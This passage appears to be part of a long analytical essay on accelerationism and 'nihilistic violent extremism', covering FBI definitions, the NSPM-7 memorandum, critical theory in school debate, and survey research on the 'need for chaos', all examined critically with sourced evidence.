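The doctrine existed before it was called accelerationist. In the 1980s the American neo-Nazi James Mason argued in his newsletter *Siege* that white supremacists had wasted their time on rallies and elections, and that killings by individuals would do more to bring down the system. He had few readers until the 2010s, when members of the web forum Iron March and the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division took up his ideas.

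*Accelerationism* (Beauchamp, 2019) dates the doctrine's rise to the aftermath of the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The alt-right, a movement of online white nationalists, had hoped to win power through demonstrations and elections. After the rally ended in a murder and national disgust, some followers turned to people who had always said that politics would fail. In March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. A heading in his manifesto used the word "accelerationism", which spread the term across the movement.

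The doctrine's argument is roughly this:

1. Western society is too corrupt for anyone to save it through elections.
2. It is already heading for collapse.
3. Violence and social division will bring the collapse sooner.
4. A white-ruled order will follow.
5. So white supremacists should make every conflict worse.

Its followers apply the last step very widely. Beauchamp found some who celebrated Islamist attacks, and one who welcomed the rise of Bernie Sanders, a Jewish socialist, because his welfare plans would supposedly bankrupt the government. This extends the argument of "the worse, the better" to murder, and it has the same weak premises. The Christchurch gunman wrote that he wanted to polarise Western society, but within a month New Zealand's parliament voted 119 to 1 to tighten the gun laws.

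He also wrote that he wanted to destroy the West's "nihilistic, hedonistic, individualistic insanity". Militant accelerationists aim for a racial state, and most would consider their enemies the nihilists. But they fail the conduct test as badly as Nechayev, because there seems to be nothing they would refuse to do.

Researchers define accelerationism by its violence. A month after the Christchurch attack, the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, reported in *White Supremacists Embrace Accelerationism* (2019) that white supremacists were using the term for their desire "to hasten the collapse of society as we know it". The Accelerationism Research Consortium, an academic group, defines accelerationism in general as the recognition that the flaws of modernity, liberalism and capitalism are causing their own "inevitable and accelerating demise", and militant accelerationism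 as the form that adds political violence or terrorism. Luxemburg would come close to meeting the general definition because she expected capitalism to break down, but Land would not, since he expects it to win.

### Land and the violent far right

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, makes the strongest claim about Land, describing far-right accelerationism as an amalgam of white supremacist beliefs and neoreaction, the anti-democratic doctrine of Land and Yarvin. But Mason was writing decades before neoreaction existed, which counts against this as an account of far-right accelerationism.

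Land may still have supplied the word. Beauchamp found that American racists made no meaningful use of it, and showed no interest in Land, until the alt-right discovered *The Dark Enlightenment*. The alt-right and neoreaction shared websites and a belief in genetic hierarchy. In 2018 the Southern Poverty Law Center found that neoreaction had influenced several posters on an alt-right site. One wrote that many of the "ideological seeds" of his Hitlerism came from the Dark Enlightenment. Beauchamp calls this only the "most likely" route, and he has no document in which a neo-Nazi takes the word from Land. Neo-Nazis also had another source for such language. In the 1970s Joseph Tommasi, whose group Mason later led, was already using the Marxist phrase "heightening the contradictions".

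In *Acceleration How?*, Whitaker denies that an obscure philosophy became a global ideology of terror. He is right that the doctrine itself did not, but the poster's remark suggests that neoreaction made some readers more receptive to Nazism, even though it did not teach it.

Land has also written favourably about the Order of Nine Angles, an occult group of British origin whose adherents have a long record of white supremacist violence. His remarks are hard to excuse, and they show that he was willing to admire writers from the violent far right. They are poor evidence that he shaped the group's doctrine, because it dates from the 1970s. On strategy, Land argues against the militants. He wrote in *The Dark Enlightenment* that the chance of a viable "ethno-supremacist politics" disappears into "a logical abyss", and his warning against relying on social chaos applies to them too. Land therefore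 probably influenced the militants' name and some of their recruits, but had very little influence on their strategy.

### "Nihilistic violent extremism"

The FBI introduced the category of "nihilistic violent extremism", or NVE, in court papers in the spring of 2025. One of its earliest uses concerned a 17-year-old in Wisconsin, accused of murdering his parents to get the money and freedom for a plot to kill President Trump. Under the bureau's definition, a nihilistic violent extremist is someone who:

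1. commits crimes,
2. does so to further "political, social, or religious goals",
3. has those goals mainly because of "a hatred of society at large",
4. and wants society to collapse, through indiscriminate chaos and destruction.

The bureau applies it mostly to online networks in which many members are minors. The best known is 764, whose members befriend children and blackmail them into harming themselves. IANS's *FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026) gives the victims' usual age as 10 to 17, though investigators have encountered some aged nine. Klippenstein, in *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, points out that minors also carry out much of the abuse, some of them former victims, and asks whether this is really terrorism. Canada was the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity. The FBI's category also includes the True Crime Community, whose members glorify mass killers,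 and small groups such as No Lives Matter that promote violence offline.

The FBI's reported caseload has risen quickly. NCITE's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a briefing from a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, reports more than 250 open investigations in 2025. NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) gives the bureau's figure for December of that year as more than 350. In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House committee that it had more than 1,474 pending cases, and IANS reports a rise of about 85 per cent in the year. That rise would imply roughly 800 cases at the start of that period, more than twice the December figure, so the bureau has probably not counted the same thing each time. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, gave a larger number, 1,700, in Senate testimony reported by Phillips (2025) in *FBI’s Patel confirms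 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*. That figure covers domestic terrorism of every kind, of which Patel said NVE was "a large chunk".

These are counts of investigations, not of attacks or plots. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identified an extremist ideology or a nihilistic subculture behind 35 attacks and plots, just under half the total. Nihilistic subcultures accounted for 16 of them, supporters of Islamic State for six and white supremacists for three. These figures fit poorly with GNET's *Behind the Skull Mask* (2024), a research overview that called militant accelerationism the dominant terrorist threat in the Western world, although one year in one country is too little evidence to settle the question.

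### What separates a nihilistic attack from an ideological one

ISD defines nihilistic violence more narrowly than the FBI does. *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, an article by its researchers in Just Security, counts an attack as nihilistic only if it has no overarching ideological motive. The article compares three attackers whom officials or reporters had called nihilistic. It accepts the label for a 16-year-old in Finland who attacked girls at his school. He wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and gave no political reason. The article rejects the label for the Wisconsin teenager, who hoped that killing Trump would start a revolution and save the white race.

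They also reject the label for the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He believed that life is suffering and that preventing births prevents suffering. He was acting on a moral doctrine, which makes him almost the opposite of a moral nihilist. In posts that investigators attribute to him, he called nihilists "sociopathic".

The terrorism researcher Jacob Ware defends the FBI's term in Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*. For years, police had encountered young men who borrowed scraps of several ideologies and seemed to care more about killing than about any cause. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress about such cases in 2021. In the year to March 2024, the largest category in Prevent, Britain's counter-radicalisation scheme, was vulnerable people with no ideology. Ware thinks a common term helps agencies work together. Parents for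 Peace, a group that helps people leave extremist movements, accepts that the definition is contested but finds the category useful in its work. The group still tries to give people an identity and somewhere to belong, but in these cases it has to replace something "closer to a void than a doctrine".

Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, wants to retire the term, which he calls an oxymoron. He argues that anyone who pursues a political goal must think something matters, while a nihilist thinks nothing does. This argument works against existential nihilism but not against political nihilism in Crosby's sense, because destruction can be a political goal even if the destroyer wants nothing afterwards. The FBI's wording is quite close to that idea.

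Clifford's better argument is that hardly anyone placed in the category fits its definition. Members of 764 mostly want status, sexual gratification or violence for its own sake, so they have no political goal. The FBI itself warns that not everyone in such networks shares a nihilistic extremist motive. No Lives Matter has a white supremacist political goal, and in 2024 it repudiated 764 for failing to follow neo-Nazi accelerationism closely enough. Without these two groups, the definition covers only people who want society to collapse and have no plans for what comes next, and Clifford gives no example of such a person.

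ISD's researchers add that hatred of society doesn't help tell extremists apart, since white supremacists and jihadists hate it too. Unlike Clifford, they want to keep the idea of nihilistic violence but drop the requirement of a political goal, because it excludes the school attackers who are the clearest cases of such violence. Their approach seems better because it would let investigators treat the Finnish boy and the Wisconsin teenager differently.

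Mislabelling causes practical problems. After the attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, CBS News reported that the attackers' motive was nihilistic violent extremism. Their purported 75-page manifesto mentioned nihilism only once, as something to fight, and both authors called themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists. Clifford has also seen people tied to 764 boasting that the government ranks them with Islamic State, so the label may be advertising the network to the teenagers it attracts.

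Ken Klippenstein, the journalist who first reported the term, suspects a political motive, and in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism* he calls it a euphemism meant to shift attention from right-wing violence. Ware thinks this is overstated, because more than two dozen arrests from earlier years would have fitted the category, but he concedes that the Wisconsin teenager should probably have been classed as a racially motivated extremist. Later testimony gives mixed support to Klippenstein's view. In May 2026, *Statement of Kash Patel* named anarchists and nihilists as the greatest domestic extremist threat and did not mention white supremacists. Six months later, Raia included racially motivated extremists among the main threats.

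### The memorandum on domestic terrorism

On 25 September 2025, fifteen days after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), contains neither "nihilistic" nor "accelerationist". Trump cites Kirk's murder, the killing of a health insurance executive, two attempts on his own life, and a more than tenfold rise in attacks on immigration officers. He argues that these were the culmination of organised campaigns that dehumanise their targets through chat forums, social media and "even educational institutions". On this view, the police have to reach the recruiters and funders before anyone dies.

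Trump groups the violence under self-described anti-fascism. He says its "common threads" include "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", support for overthrowing the government, extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality.

The memorandum does not make any of these opinions a crime. Trump orders the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate recruitment for political violence and those who fund it, and tells agents to prioritise offences such as assault, arson and conspiracy. He also asks the attorney general, Pam Bondi, to identify "recurrent motivations" and other signs common to violent groups, and to propose groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations. Bondi sent prosecutors her instructions on 4 December 2025, according to the Council on Foundations' *Countering Domestic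 Terrorism and Organized Political Violence (NSPM-7)*. By May 2026 a new centre with staff from ten agencies was carrying out the policy.

The government can reasonably argue that it needs to understand motives, as it does with jihadists, and that it shouldn't wait for the next assassination before acting. Critics reply that Trump chose his evidence selectively. Donahue (2025), in *NSPM-7*, a commentary for the Sisters of Mercy, a Catholic order, notes that Trump omits the January 2021 storming of the Capitol and the June 2025 attacks on two Minnesota legislators and their spouses. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) objects that he has in effect added charities, their donors and activists to his list of the "enemy within". An investigation can deter donors even if it never leads to a charge.

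The claim of central organisation also looks weak. At a hearing in December 2025, an FBI official called antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement, the country's biggest threat. KSL's *FBI official calls antifa biggest US threat but provides few details* reports that he did not answer a question about where it was based and called its membership "very fluid". The memorandum also cites attempts on Trump's life, including the shooting in Butler, Pennsylvania, which Ware gives as an example of violence with little ideology behind it.

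A "common thread" can also be nearly useless for finding terrorists. Suppose twenty million American adults oppose capitalism and a hundred of them commit political violence in a year. Even if they were the country's only attackers, an agent who picked an anti-capitalist at random would have a one in 200,000 chance of picking an attacker.

### Would a Marxist or Afro-pessimist text qualify?

No text could meet the FBI's definition by itself, because the definition requires criminal conduct. But a reader can still check whether a text's ideas match the rest of each description.

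| Text | Militant accelerationism | NVE, apart from the crime | Themes in NSPM-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Communist Manifesto* | No: workers should take power and run production | No: the aim is a better society | Yes: anti-capitalism, overthrow of governments |
| Wilderson's *Afropessimism* | No: more anti-Black violence would strengthen the order he opposes | Partly: he wants civil society to end, but not through indiscriminate chaos | Probably, depending on what counts as extremism on race |
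| Mason's *Siege* | Yes | Partly: he wants collapse, but for a racial state | Overthrow and race, but it is hardly anti-fascist |

Wilderson comes closer than Marx to the FBI's idea of nihilism because he offers no vision of a new world. But an investigator could describe his view as hatred of society at large only by ignoring his reasons for condemning the existing world.

Marx and Engels do call for the forcible overthrow of existing social conditions. In a joint report on domestic terrorism, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security state that strong rhetoric, or even a "generalized philosophic embrace of violent tactics", is not violent extremism and that the Constitution may protect it. The Supreme Court had gone further in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

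If someone burned down a police station and had an annotated copy of *Afropessimism* at home, prosecutors could use the book as evidence of motive, but the crime would be arson. A student who owns the *Communist Manifesto* and breaks no law meets none of the definitions, but she holds one of the opinions the president has told federal investigators to associate with terrorism.

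## What student debaters argue and what young people believe

Trump's memorandum lists "educational institutions" among the places where organised campaigns prepare people for violence. Bodnick tried to count the radical arguments in one school activity, competitive debate. She went through all the recorded semifinals and finals from 2015 to 2023 of the Tournament of Champions, the most selective event of the American season. She reports in Slow Boring that critical theory featured in about two-thirds of the Policy rounds, almost half of the Lincoln-Douglas rounds and 12.5 per cent of the Public Forum rounds. Lincoln-Douglas is a one-against-one format that leans towards ethics, and Public Forum is a newer format meant for a general audience.

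Each tournament has two semifinals and a final, so nine years give at most 27 rounds per format. Two-thirds of 27 is 18, and almost half is 12 or 13. No whole number of rounds is 12.5 per cent of 27, so that figure probably means three rounds in 24, though one in 8 or two in 16 would also fit. If the total was 24, one more round with a kritik would have raised the figure to 17 per cent.

Kevin Klyman, a former Public Forum debater and coach, did a similar calculation in a comment on Slow Boring. As far as he knows, nobody else posted video of a late Public Forum round from the 2016 tournament, so at least two recordings are missing. Such gaps matter less for Policy, where the share is too large for a few missing recordings to change the overall picture.

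The word "featured" is a bigger problem. In *For Argument's Sake*, a memoir of her years as a Policy debater, the critic Rothfeld describes how the first negative speaker lays out several unrelated objections, often including a kritik, and a later speaker chooses which to drop. A kritik that took up one minute and was then dropped might therefore count the same as one that both teams argued about for an hour and a half. Bodnick doesn't explain how she treated dropped kritiks.

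Bodnick admits that elite rounds are an imperfect guide to local leagues, but argues that thousands of students watch the recordings and copy what wins. A former Policy debater told her that this happened in Salt Lake City. Klyman replies that inexperienced parents judge most Public Forum rounds, and that a team copying the champions at the Illinois state tournament would lose every debate. He estimates that nobody needs to know any critical theory in at least nine out of ten Public Forum tournaments, though this is one coach's impression from ten years in the activity. Bodnick's count shows that kritiks are common at the top of Policy and Lincoln-Douglas, but it doesn't measure how common they are among the hundreds of thousands of students who debate elsewhere.

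### What the judges want

Bodnick also read the preferences that judges publish before a tournament. One judge at the 2023 Tournament of Champions wrote, "Before anything else, including being a debate judge, I am a Marxist-Leninist-Maoist", and promised never to vote for arguments that capitalism is good. *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a podcast from the American free-speech group FIRE, quotes another judge who would consider accusations about an opponent's personal behaviour. A student who is assigned the Maoist judge cannot win by defending capitalism, whatever the student believes. Many tournaments let teams veto a few judges, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

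Other preferences in Bodnick's list are much milder. One judge promises only a fair hearing to debaters who run a kritik, or "K": "You will not lose my ballot just for running a K. Ever." According to Klyman, Bodnick counted 57 of the 128 Public Forum judges as willing to vote for critical theory. Klyman asks whether the 57 include the judge who would rather not hear kritiks "but I'll try my best to evaluate them".

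Parliamentary debate, the format in which Bodnick competed, provides the clearest evidence that judges shape what students argue. In 2019, opponents of critical theory won seats on the board of its national league and picked championship judges who would not vote for kritiks. Kritiks then became less common, which supports Bodnick's claim about incentives. The decline also suggests that many of the students were not strongly attached to these arguments, since they gave them up once kritiks stopped winning.

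### Three sample kritiks and their sources

The first two of Bodnick's three samples come from the Oregon FV Playbook, a collection of college arguments that many high-school debaters use. In the Marxist sample, the speaker answers a proposal to raise the minimum wage by calling it "irrelevant in the grand scheme of capitalism". The speaker asks the judge to act as a historian, choose the team that explains the topic better, and so endorse the labour theory of value.

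Marx held that theory but did not think wages irrelevant. In 1865 he argued at length against John Weston, a fellow member of the First International, who claimed that workers gained nothing by winning higher pay. Marx told workers to fight for higher pay but warned them not to mistake it for a cure. The kritik includes his warning but omits his support for the fight over wages. It is still not accelerationist, because a judge's endorsement of a theory of value does not speed anything up.

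In the second sample, the debaters respond to a proposal to send more American troops to the Korean border. They draw on securitization theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others developed in the 1990s. In this theory, leaders securitize an issue when they present it as a threat to survival and persuade an audience that ordinary rules no longer apply. Wæver generally preferred to return such issues to ordinary politics. The debaters make a more sweeping argument, blaming "the dominance of Western rationalism" and mentioning extermination, but they ask only for room to think about North Korea differently. A government that took their advice would probably send fewer troops and negotiate for longer, which is close to the opposite of accelerationism.

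A camp for parliamentary debaters taught a sample Afro-pessimist argument that an affirmative team could present instead of defending a carbon tax. Its author argues that Enlightenment philosophy defines Black people as slaves, that society remained rotten to the core after slavery ended, and that "the only way to fix it is to burn down civil society".

The sample leaves out much of Wilderson's argument. Without his premise that civil society needs Black people to remain slaves, it doesn't show that burning is the only way. It also attributes the problem to a philosophy that fails to value Black people, whereas Wilderson means a position in society that better values would not change, and he does not propose to fix society. A judge who doesn't know what he means by "civil society" may also picture burning streets.

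The sample is closer to Bazarov, who wanted to clear the site first, than to Wilderson or Land. One could fairly call it reckless. It also comes near political nihilism by Crosby's definition, since no positive message follows the burning, although the word "fix" suggests hope for a better society afterwards. It isn't accelerationist, because the speaker wants to destroy civil society and names no existing process to speed up.

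### Looking for Land and Baudrillard

Some debaters do read authors who are closer to accelerationism. One of the same judges' preferences comes from a coach who knows the literature on cybernetics and on the French sociologist Jean Baudrillard. Noys coined "accelerationism" partly with Baudrillard in mind. In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), Baudrillard suggested pushing a system's own logic until it reverses. Bodnick's label would fit a kritik built on that idea much better than it fits her three samples.

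*OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of evidence that could support a proper count. High-school and college teams posted the evidence online for the seasons from 2014 to 2022. The collection has 4.8 million entries, with 2.8 million from Policy debate and only 43,131 from Public Forum. Each entry is a "card", a quotation with its source and a one-line summary that a debater wrote to suit the argument. A language model also labeled 85,600 cards by type of argument, including kritiks, and by the critical framework each invokes.

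A researcher could search these cards for Land's name in an afternoon, but interpreting the results would take longer. Debaters copy one another's cards, and removing the duplicates leaves about 756,000, less than a sixth of the total. The full set is better for measuring how popular an argument is, and the smaller set is better for measuring how many different arguments there are. A card that mentions Land may be an attack on him, prepared in case an opponent brought him up. Teams also post many cards they never read aloud. Roush and colleagues warn that nobody has checked the model's labels against expert judges on a large scale.

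The card they print as an example comes from a kritik of capitalism, and the debater's summary of it begins, "Capitalist accumulation is unsustainable, causes extinction and planetary immiseration." Land wants accumulation to continue, whereas a debater who argues that it causes extinction presumably wants it to stop. One card cannot show what is typical, but a search that counted every attack on capitalism as accelerationist would misclassify this one.

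### Winning with an argument and believing it

In 2008–09, when the national topic was alternative energy, Rothfeld and her teammates argued that rejecting a tax credit would lead to nuclear war. Almost every argument ended in nuclear war. Neither the speaker nor anyone else in the room believed it, she writes, because belief "was beside the point". It would be inconsistent to treat kritiks as evidence of what debaters believe while treating the nuclear war arguments as part of the game.

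Defenders of debate also point out that tournaments assign the sides. Washington Examiner's *How high school policy debate predicted the culture wars*, an essay by the teacher and former debater Will Collins, explains that each team argues the affirmative in half its rounds and the negative in the other half. This defence works well for ordinary arguments but less well for kritiks, because a tournament can make a student oppose a carbon tax but cannot make her use Wilderson's ideas to do it. Some teams run the same kritik on both sides all year, so they never have to argue against it.

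Opponents have standard answers to a kritik. The affirmative can argue that the kritik is off the topic and bad for debate, that the plan does more good than the rethinking the kritik calls for, or that the judge can support both. Bodnick objects that many judges will not accept a defence of capitalism, so students have to answer from the left. They might say that Marxism is a poor remedy for capitalism and Afro-pessimism a better one. Collins describes the reverse, where students object that race-based arguments excuse capitalism. Either way, students spend a good deal of time criticising radical theories, often while pretending to believe a different one.

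Some debaters clearly meant what they said. Collins retells Joe Miller's book *Cross-X* (2007), about a team of Black students from Central High School, a struggling school in Kansas City. They slowed down their speeches, played music and argued that the rules of debate were racist and shut people out. One Central graduate later won both main college championships with similar arguments. But the students wanted to reform debate by changing its rules, and they kept going to tournaments to argue for this.

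Arguments can also persuade the people who make them. Rothfeld recalls that she and her friends often became convinced of something while researching it, for instance that American hawkishness had caused international disasters, and she still thinks so. Another former debater, commenting anonymously on Slow Boring, writes that they and their friends "were never true believers" and would take either side on NATO to suit the judge. The commenter adds that reading such authors at about 16 left their sense of self wavering for a while between a leftist ideal and a wish to make a lot of money. These are a few adults' memories, and people who write about school debate decades later may have taken it more seriously than most debaters did.

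Bodnick worries that kritiks lead young people to disengage from elections, but she also gives some evidence against this when she writes that many former debaters take public service jobs and "vote consistently". Her list of famous debaters supports neither view, since Kennedy, Nixon and most of the others left school long before kritiks arrived in the 1990s. The first students to grow up with kritiks are now in their forties. A survey comparing their voting records with those of classmates who did not debate would test her conclusion much better than their speeches would.

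### What debating does to students

The best study of debate's effects, Schueler and Larned's *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-Going* (2023), examined schoolwork. It followed students in Boston's public schools from 2008 to 2017, most of them from schools that served many poor students of colour. Schueler and Larned compared each student's results before and after joining a Policy team, so fixed differences between students, such as a bookish home, could not distort the findings.

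Debaters' English scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations, which Schueler and Larned put at about two-thirds of a normal year's learning in ninth grade. The gains were mostly in analysis rather than rote skills, and the weakest students gained the most. Mathematics, attendance and discipline did not suffer. Debaters also seemed more likely to finish school and go on to college.

This method cannot separate the effect of debate from the effect of a student deciding to take school seriously in the same year she joins the team. Students graduate only once, so the results for graduation and college depend on comparing different students, which is less reliable. The students had also chosen to debate, and the programme might do less for classmates who had to be persuaded to join.

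Schueler and Larned did not measure students' politics. *Study*, a summary from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), reports that they left civic skills to future research, including seeing other people's perspectives and engaging with the policy process. The Boston results therefore count against the idea that Policy debate is a waste of time, but not against the idea that it radicalises people. A good way to test the second idea would have been to compare the political views of students who joined parliamentary debate just before kritiks fell out of favour in 2019 with those of students who joined just after.

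### The need for chaos

In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, the political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) tried to measure how many people want to wreck the existing order so as to start afresh, a wish they call the need for chaos. In eight American surveys between 2018 and 2022, they asked a total of 10,921 people how far they agreed with seven statements. They think the need for chaos arises when people who crave status feel lonely or pushed aside.

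Most people rejected the statements. In the first survey the average was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher scorers were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, including rumours about the party they supported. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the need for chaos were about 10 points more willing to share, on a 100-point scale.

Scores were highest among people who thought they were losing their place in society. Black men averaged 0.30, Black women 0.28, white men 0.25 and white women 0.22. The researchers connect the higher scores among Black respondents with greater worry about their standing, but white men who felt threatened reacted most strongly. These averages differ little, and even a score of 0.30 is well on the side of disagreement.

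Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues had used the same statements in an earlier article, *Some people just want to watch the world burn*. In December 2018 and January 2019, they surveyed about 5,000 people each in the United States and Britain and about 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. They sorted respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers. The table gives each group's average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

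| Statement, shortened | Low chaos | Rebuilders | Medium chaos | High chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign natural disasters give me a kick | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 |
| I fantasize about a disaster that lets a few survivors start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 |
| Society should burn to the ground | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 |
| Let our political and social institutions burn | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
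| We cannot fix our institutions and must start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| I need chaos around me or I get bored | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 |
| Sometimes I feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 |

In the United States, 69 per cent of people were in the low group, 17 per cent in the medium group and 5 per cent in the high group, and 10 per cent were rebuilders. The high group ranged from 3 per cent in Britain to 10 per cent in Canada. Arceneaux and colleagues add the rebuilders to the high group and conclude that between 15 and 19 per cent of people crave chaos to some degree.

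This total seems too high. On average, the rebuilders only just agree that institutions are beyond repair, and they slightly disagree with burning society to the ground. They have almost no desire to destroy beautiful things. PsyPost's *Need for chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that many of these people imagine rebuilding institutions without violence. Yet in the 2023 article, three of the same researchers write that chaos-seekers "are not idealists" who want a better society for everyone. That may be true of the high group, but rebuilders outnumbered that group two to one in the United States.

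The single score can mislead when applied to radicals. A committed revolutionary might strongly agree with the two statements about institutions and strongly disagree with the other five. Her average would be (7 + 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 7, or about 2.7. A bored respondent who chose the midpoint every time would score 4 and appear to want chaos far more than the revolutionary does. Garrison would probably have scored low even in the year he burned a copy of the Constitution.

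The evidence on age is mixed. After controlling for education, ideology and personality, Arceneaux and colleagues found that young people and men were more likely to be rebuilders or in the high group. But they found no large or consistent differences between generations. Among American men without a degree, they estimated that 21 per cent of Millennials and 13 per cent of Baby Boomers were rebuilders, with 1 per cent of each generation in the high group. Among men with a degree, they estimated that Millennials were slightly less likely than Boomers to be in either group.

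Millennials were also the youngest generation in the analysis. A debater who was 16 when Bodnick's article appeared was about 11 during the survey. The 2023 article includes people surveyed as late as 2022, but its main analyses use age only as a control. Neither article can show that today's teenagers want chaos more than their parents did.

Most kritiks come from the left, but the survey did not find the wish for chaos mainly there. In all four countries the high group was largest, or nearly so, among people who placed themselves on the far right. For an older American man without a degree, the estimated chance of being in the high group was 6 per cent if he was on the far right and 3 per cent if he was on the far left.

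### Replications and doubts

In the newest test, *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) translated the seven statements and gave them to 817 German speakers recruited online. The answers reflected two related attitudes, enjoying destruction and wanting to tear things down in order to rebuild, which matches the distinction that Arceneaux and colleagues drew. A longer version with two added statements in favour of order did not form a coherent scale, perhaps because people can dislike talk of law and order without wanting chaos.

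Three-quarters of the German speakers averaged below 2 and nobody averaged above 5.3, whereas the high group in the earlier survey averaged about 6. If 3 to 10 per cent of people belonged to such a group, it should have included between 25 and 80 of these 817 people, and at least some of them should have scored 6 or more. The sample did not represent the population, and German speakers may differ from Canadians. But Bertrams and Krispenz also excluded people who failed an attention check or admitted to not answering seriously. Arceneaux and colleagues had noticed that many people in their medium group habitually pick the midpoint, and that in America and Britain its members often admitted to not taking surveys seriously, so some of the high group may have been joking too.

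People who scored higher on the scale in the German study were more inclined to justify political violence. The correlation was 0.48, which is strong for this kind of research but leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The link with low social status, which is central to the theory, was weak. Conservatism and liberalism had no clear connection with the scale.

High scorers also tended to score high on one part of a scale for left-wing authoritarianism, which includes the statement that we must replace the established order "by any means necessary". *The Dark Side of Ideology* criticises that scale for mixing opposition to the system with support for violence, which makes it circular to use the scale to predict support for violence. The same objection applies to the need for chaos. Both scales partly measure whether people want the established order destroyed, so a correlation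 between them is to be expected.

All of this research relies on self-reports, and most of it compares different people at one point in time, so it cannot show whether feeling excluded makes people want chaos or whether wanting chaos makes them unpopular. Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory*, which discusses the research alongside the white nationalist Richard Spencer, notes that the researchers did not claim a necessary link with white supremacy or violence. None of the researchers asked respondents whether they had debated at school or read critical theory.

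### Polls and memes

Ordinary opinion polls cover younger people, but their questions are vaguer. The Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025 surveyed about 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 29. Only 13 per cent thought the country was heading in the right direction, and 59 per cent saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. The first result doesn't show whether they think reform is possible, since a loyal Democrat who expected to win the next election could easily be unhappy with the country's direction. The second makes it unlikely that young people in general share e/acc's enthusiasm, though someone who fears for her own job could still support faster AI because she wants better medicines.

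Polls about violence need even more care. In a survey of more than 68,000 college students that FIRE published in September 2025, about a third said that using violence to stop a campus speech could be acceptable, a figure that includes everyone who answered "rarely". The result is alarming for anyone who speaks on a campus, but it doesn't show that these students want society to collapse. They may also have had different acts in mind, from a shove to a riot. The political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents inflate estimates of support for political violence.

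Memes are harder to study, because researchers can see an image spread without knowing what anyone meant by it. In a 2018 study, Savvas Zannettou and colleagues traced 160 million images across Twitter, Reddit, 4chan and Gab. They grouped near-identical pictures and used the timing of posts to estimate which communities had influenced which. They found that a few fringe communities considerably influenced what reached larger sites. The same method could show that an accelerationist joke about collapse began on a neo-Nazi board, but not whether the teenager who reposted it knew where it came from or agreed with it.

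Researchers can at least use surveys to ask people why they share things. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023) reports on "By any memes necessary", a study of conspiracy theories rather than nihilist jokes. The study concluded that partisanship and chaos played more nuanced roles than earlier research had suggested. When Petersen and colleagues asked about motives, people with a greater need for chaos were more likely to say that they shared rumours to mobilise others against groups they disliked, and that their friends would find the rumours funny. They were less likely to say that they had picked the rumours closest to the truth.

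## The case for treating these positions as one

A critic can accept that Marxist critique, Afro-pessimism and accelerationism have different aims and still group them by their common ancestry, their dismissal of earlier thinkers, their attacks on "the human", or their effect on readers. Surveys of what young people want cannot settle whether the three belong together as ideas.

### Ancestry

Nick Land started out as a fairly familiar kind of critical theorist. A student who read his late-1980s essay "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest" without his name on it would probably group it with Fanon's work. The essay argued that capitalism draws poor people into the labour market while keeping them at a distance. Land's model was apartheid South Africa, where the white government used black workers in its mines and cities but assigned them homelands elsewhere. He thought the modern nation-state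 worked the same way. He called the result "passive genocide" and hoped that a militant, violent feminism would end it, because women had no stake in patriarchy or the nation.

In their *Editors' Introduction* to Land's collected writings, Mackay and Brassier (2011) deny that his later praise of capitalism betrayed this early work, and they find a "startling consistency" throughout his writing. Even in the apartheid essay, Land wanted an "extrapolation" of the forces that capitalism had partly released, rather than a "critique" of them. If Mackay and Brassier are right, a critic can say that Land only followed critical theory where it was already heading, and that others who start from the same books may end up there too.

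Afro-pessimists share some of Land's reading. In *Afro-Pessimism and the End of Redemption*, Wilderson writes of a "libidinal economy", roughly the unconscious wants and fears that hold a person together. Lyotard had used the same phrase as the title of his "evil book". Land and Wilderson also both use Freud's *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920), which tries to explain why people keep returning to painful experiences, but for unrelated purposes. Land extended Freud's idea of trauma to the formation of the Earth 4.5 billion years ago, and concluded that everything, including rocks, strains to escape its own structure. Wilderson cites the book only to deny that Freud's compulsion to repeat explains the repeated violence in one of his own poems.

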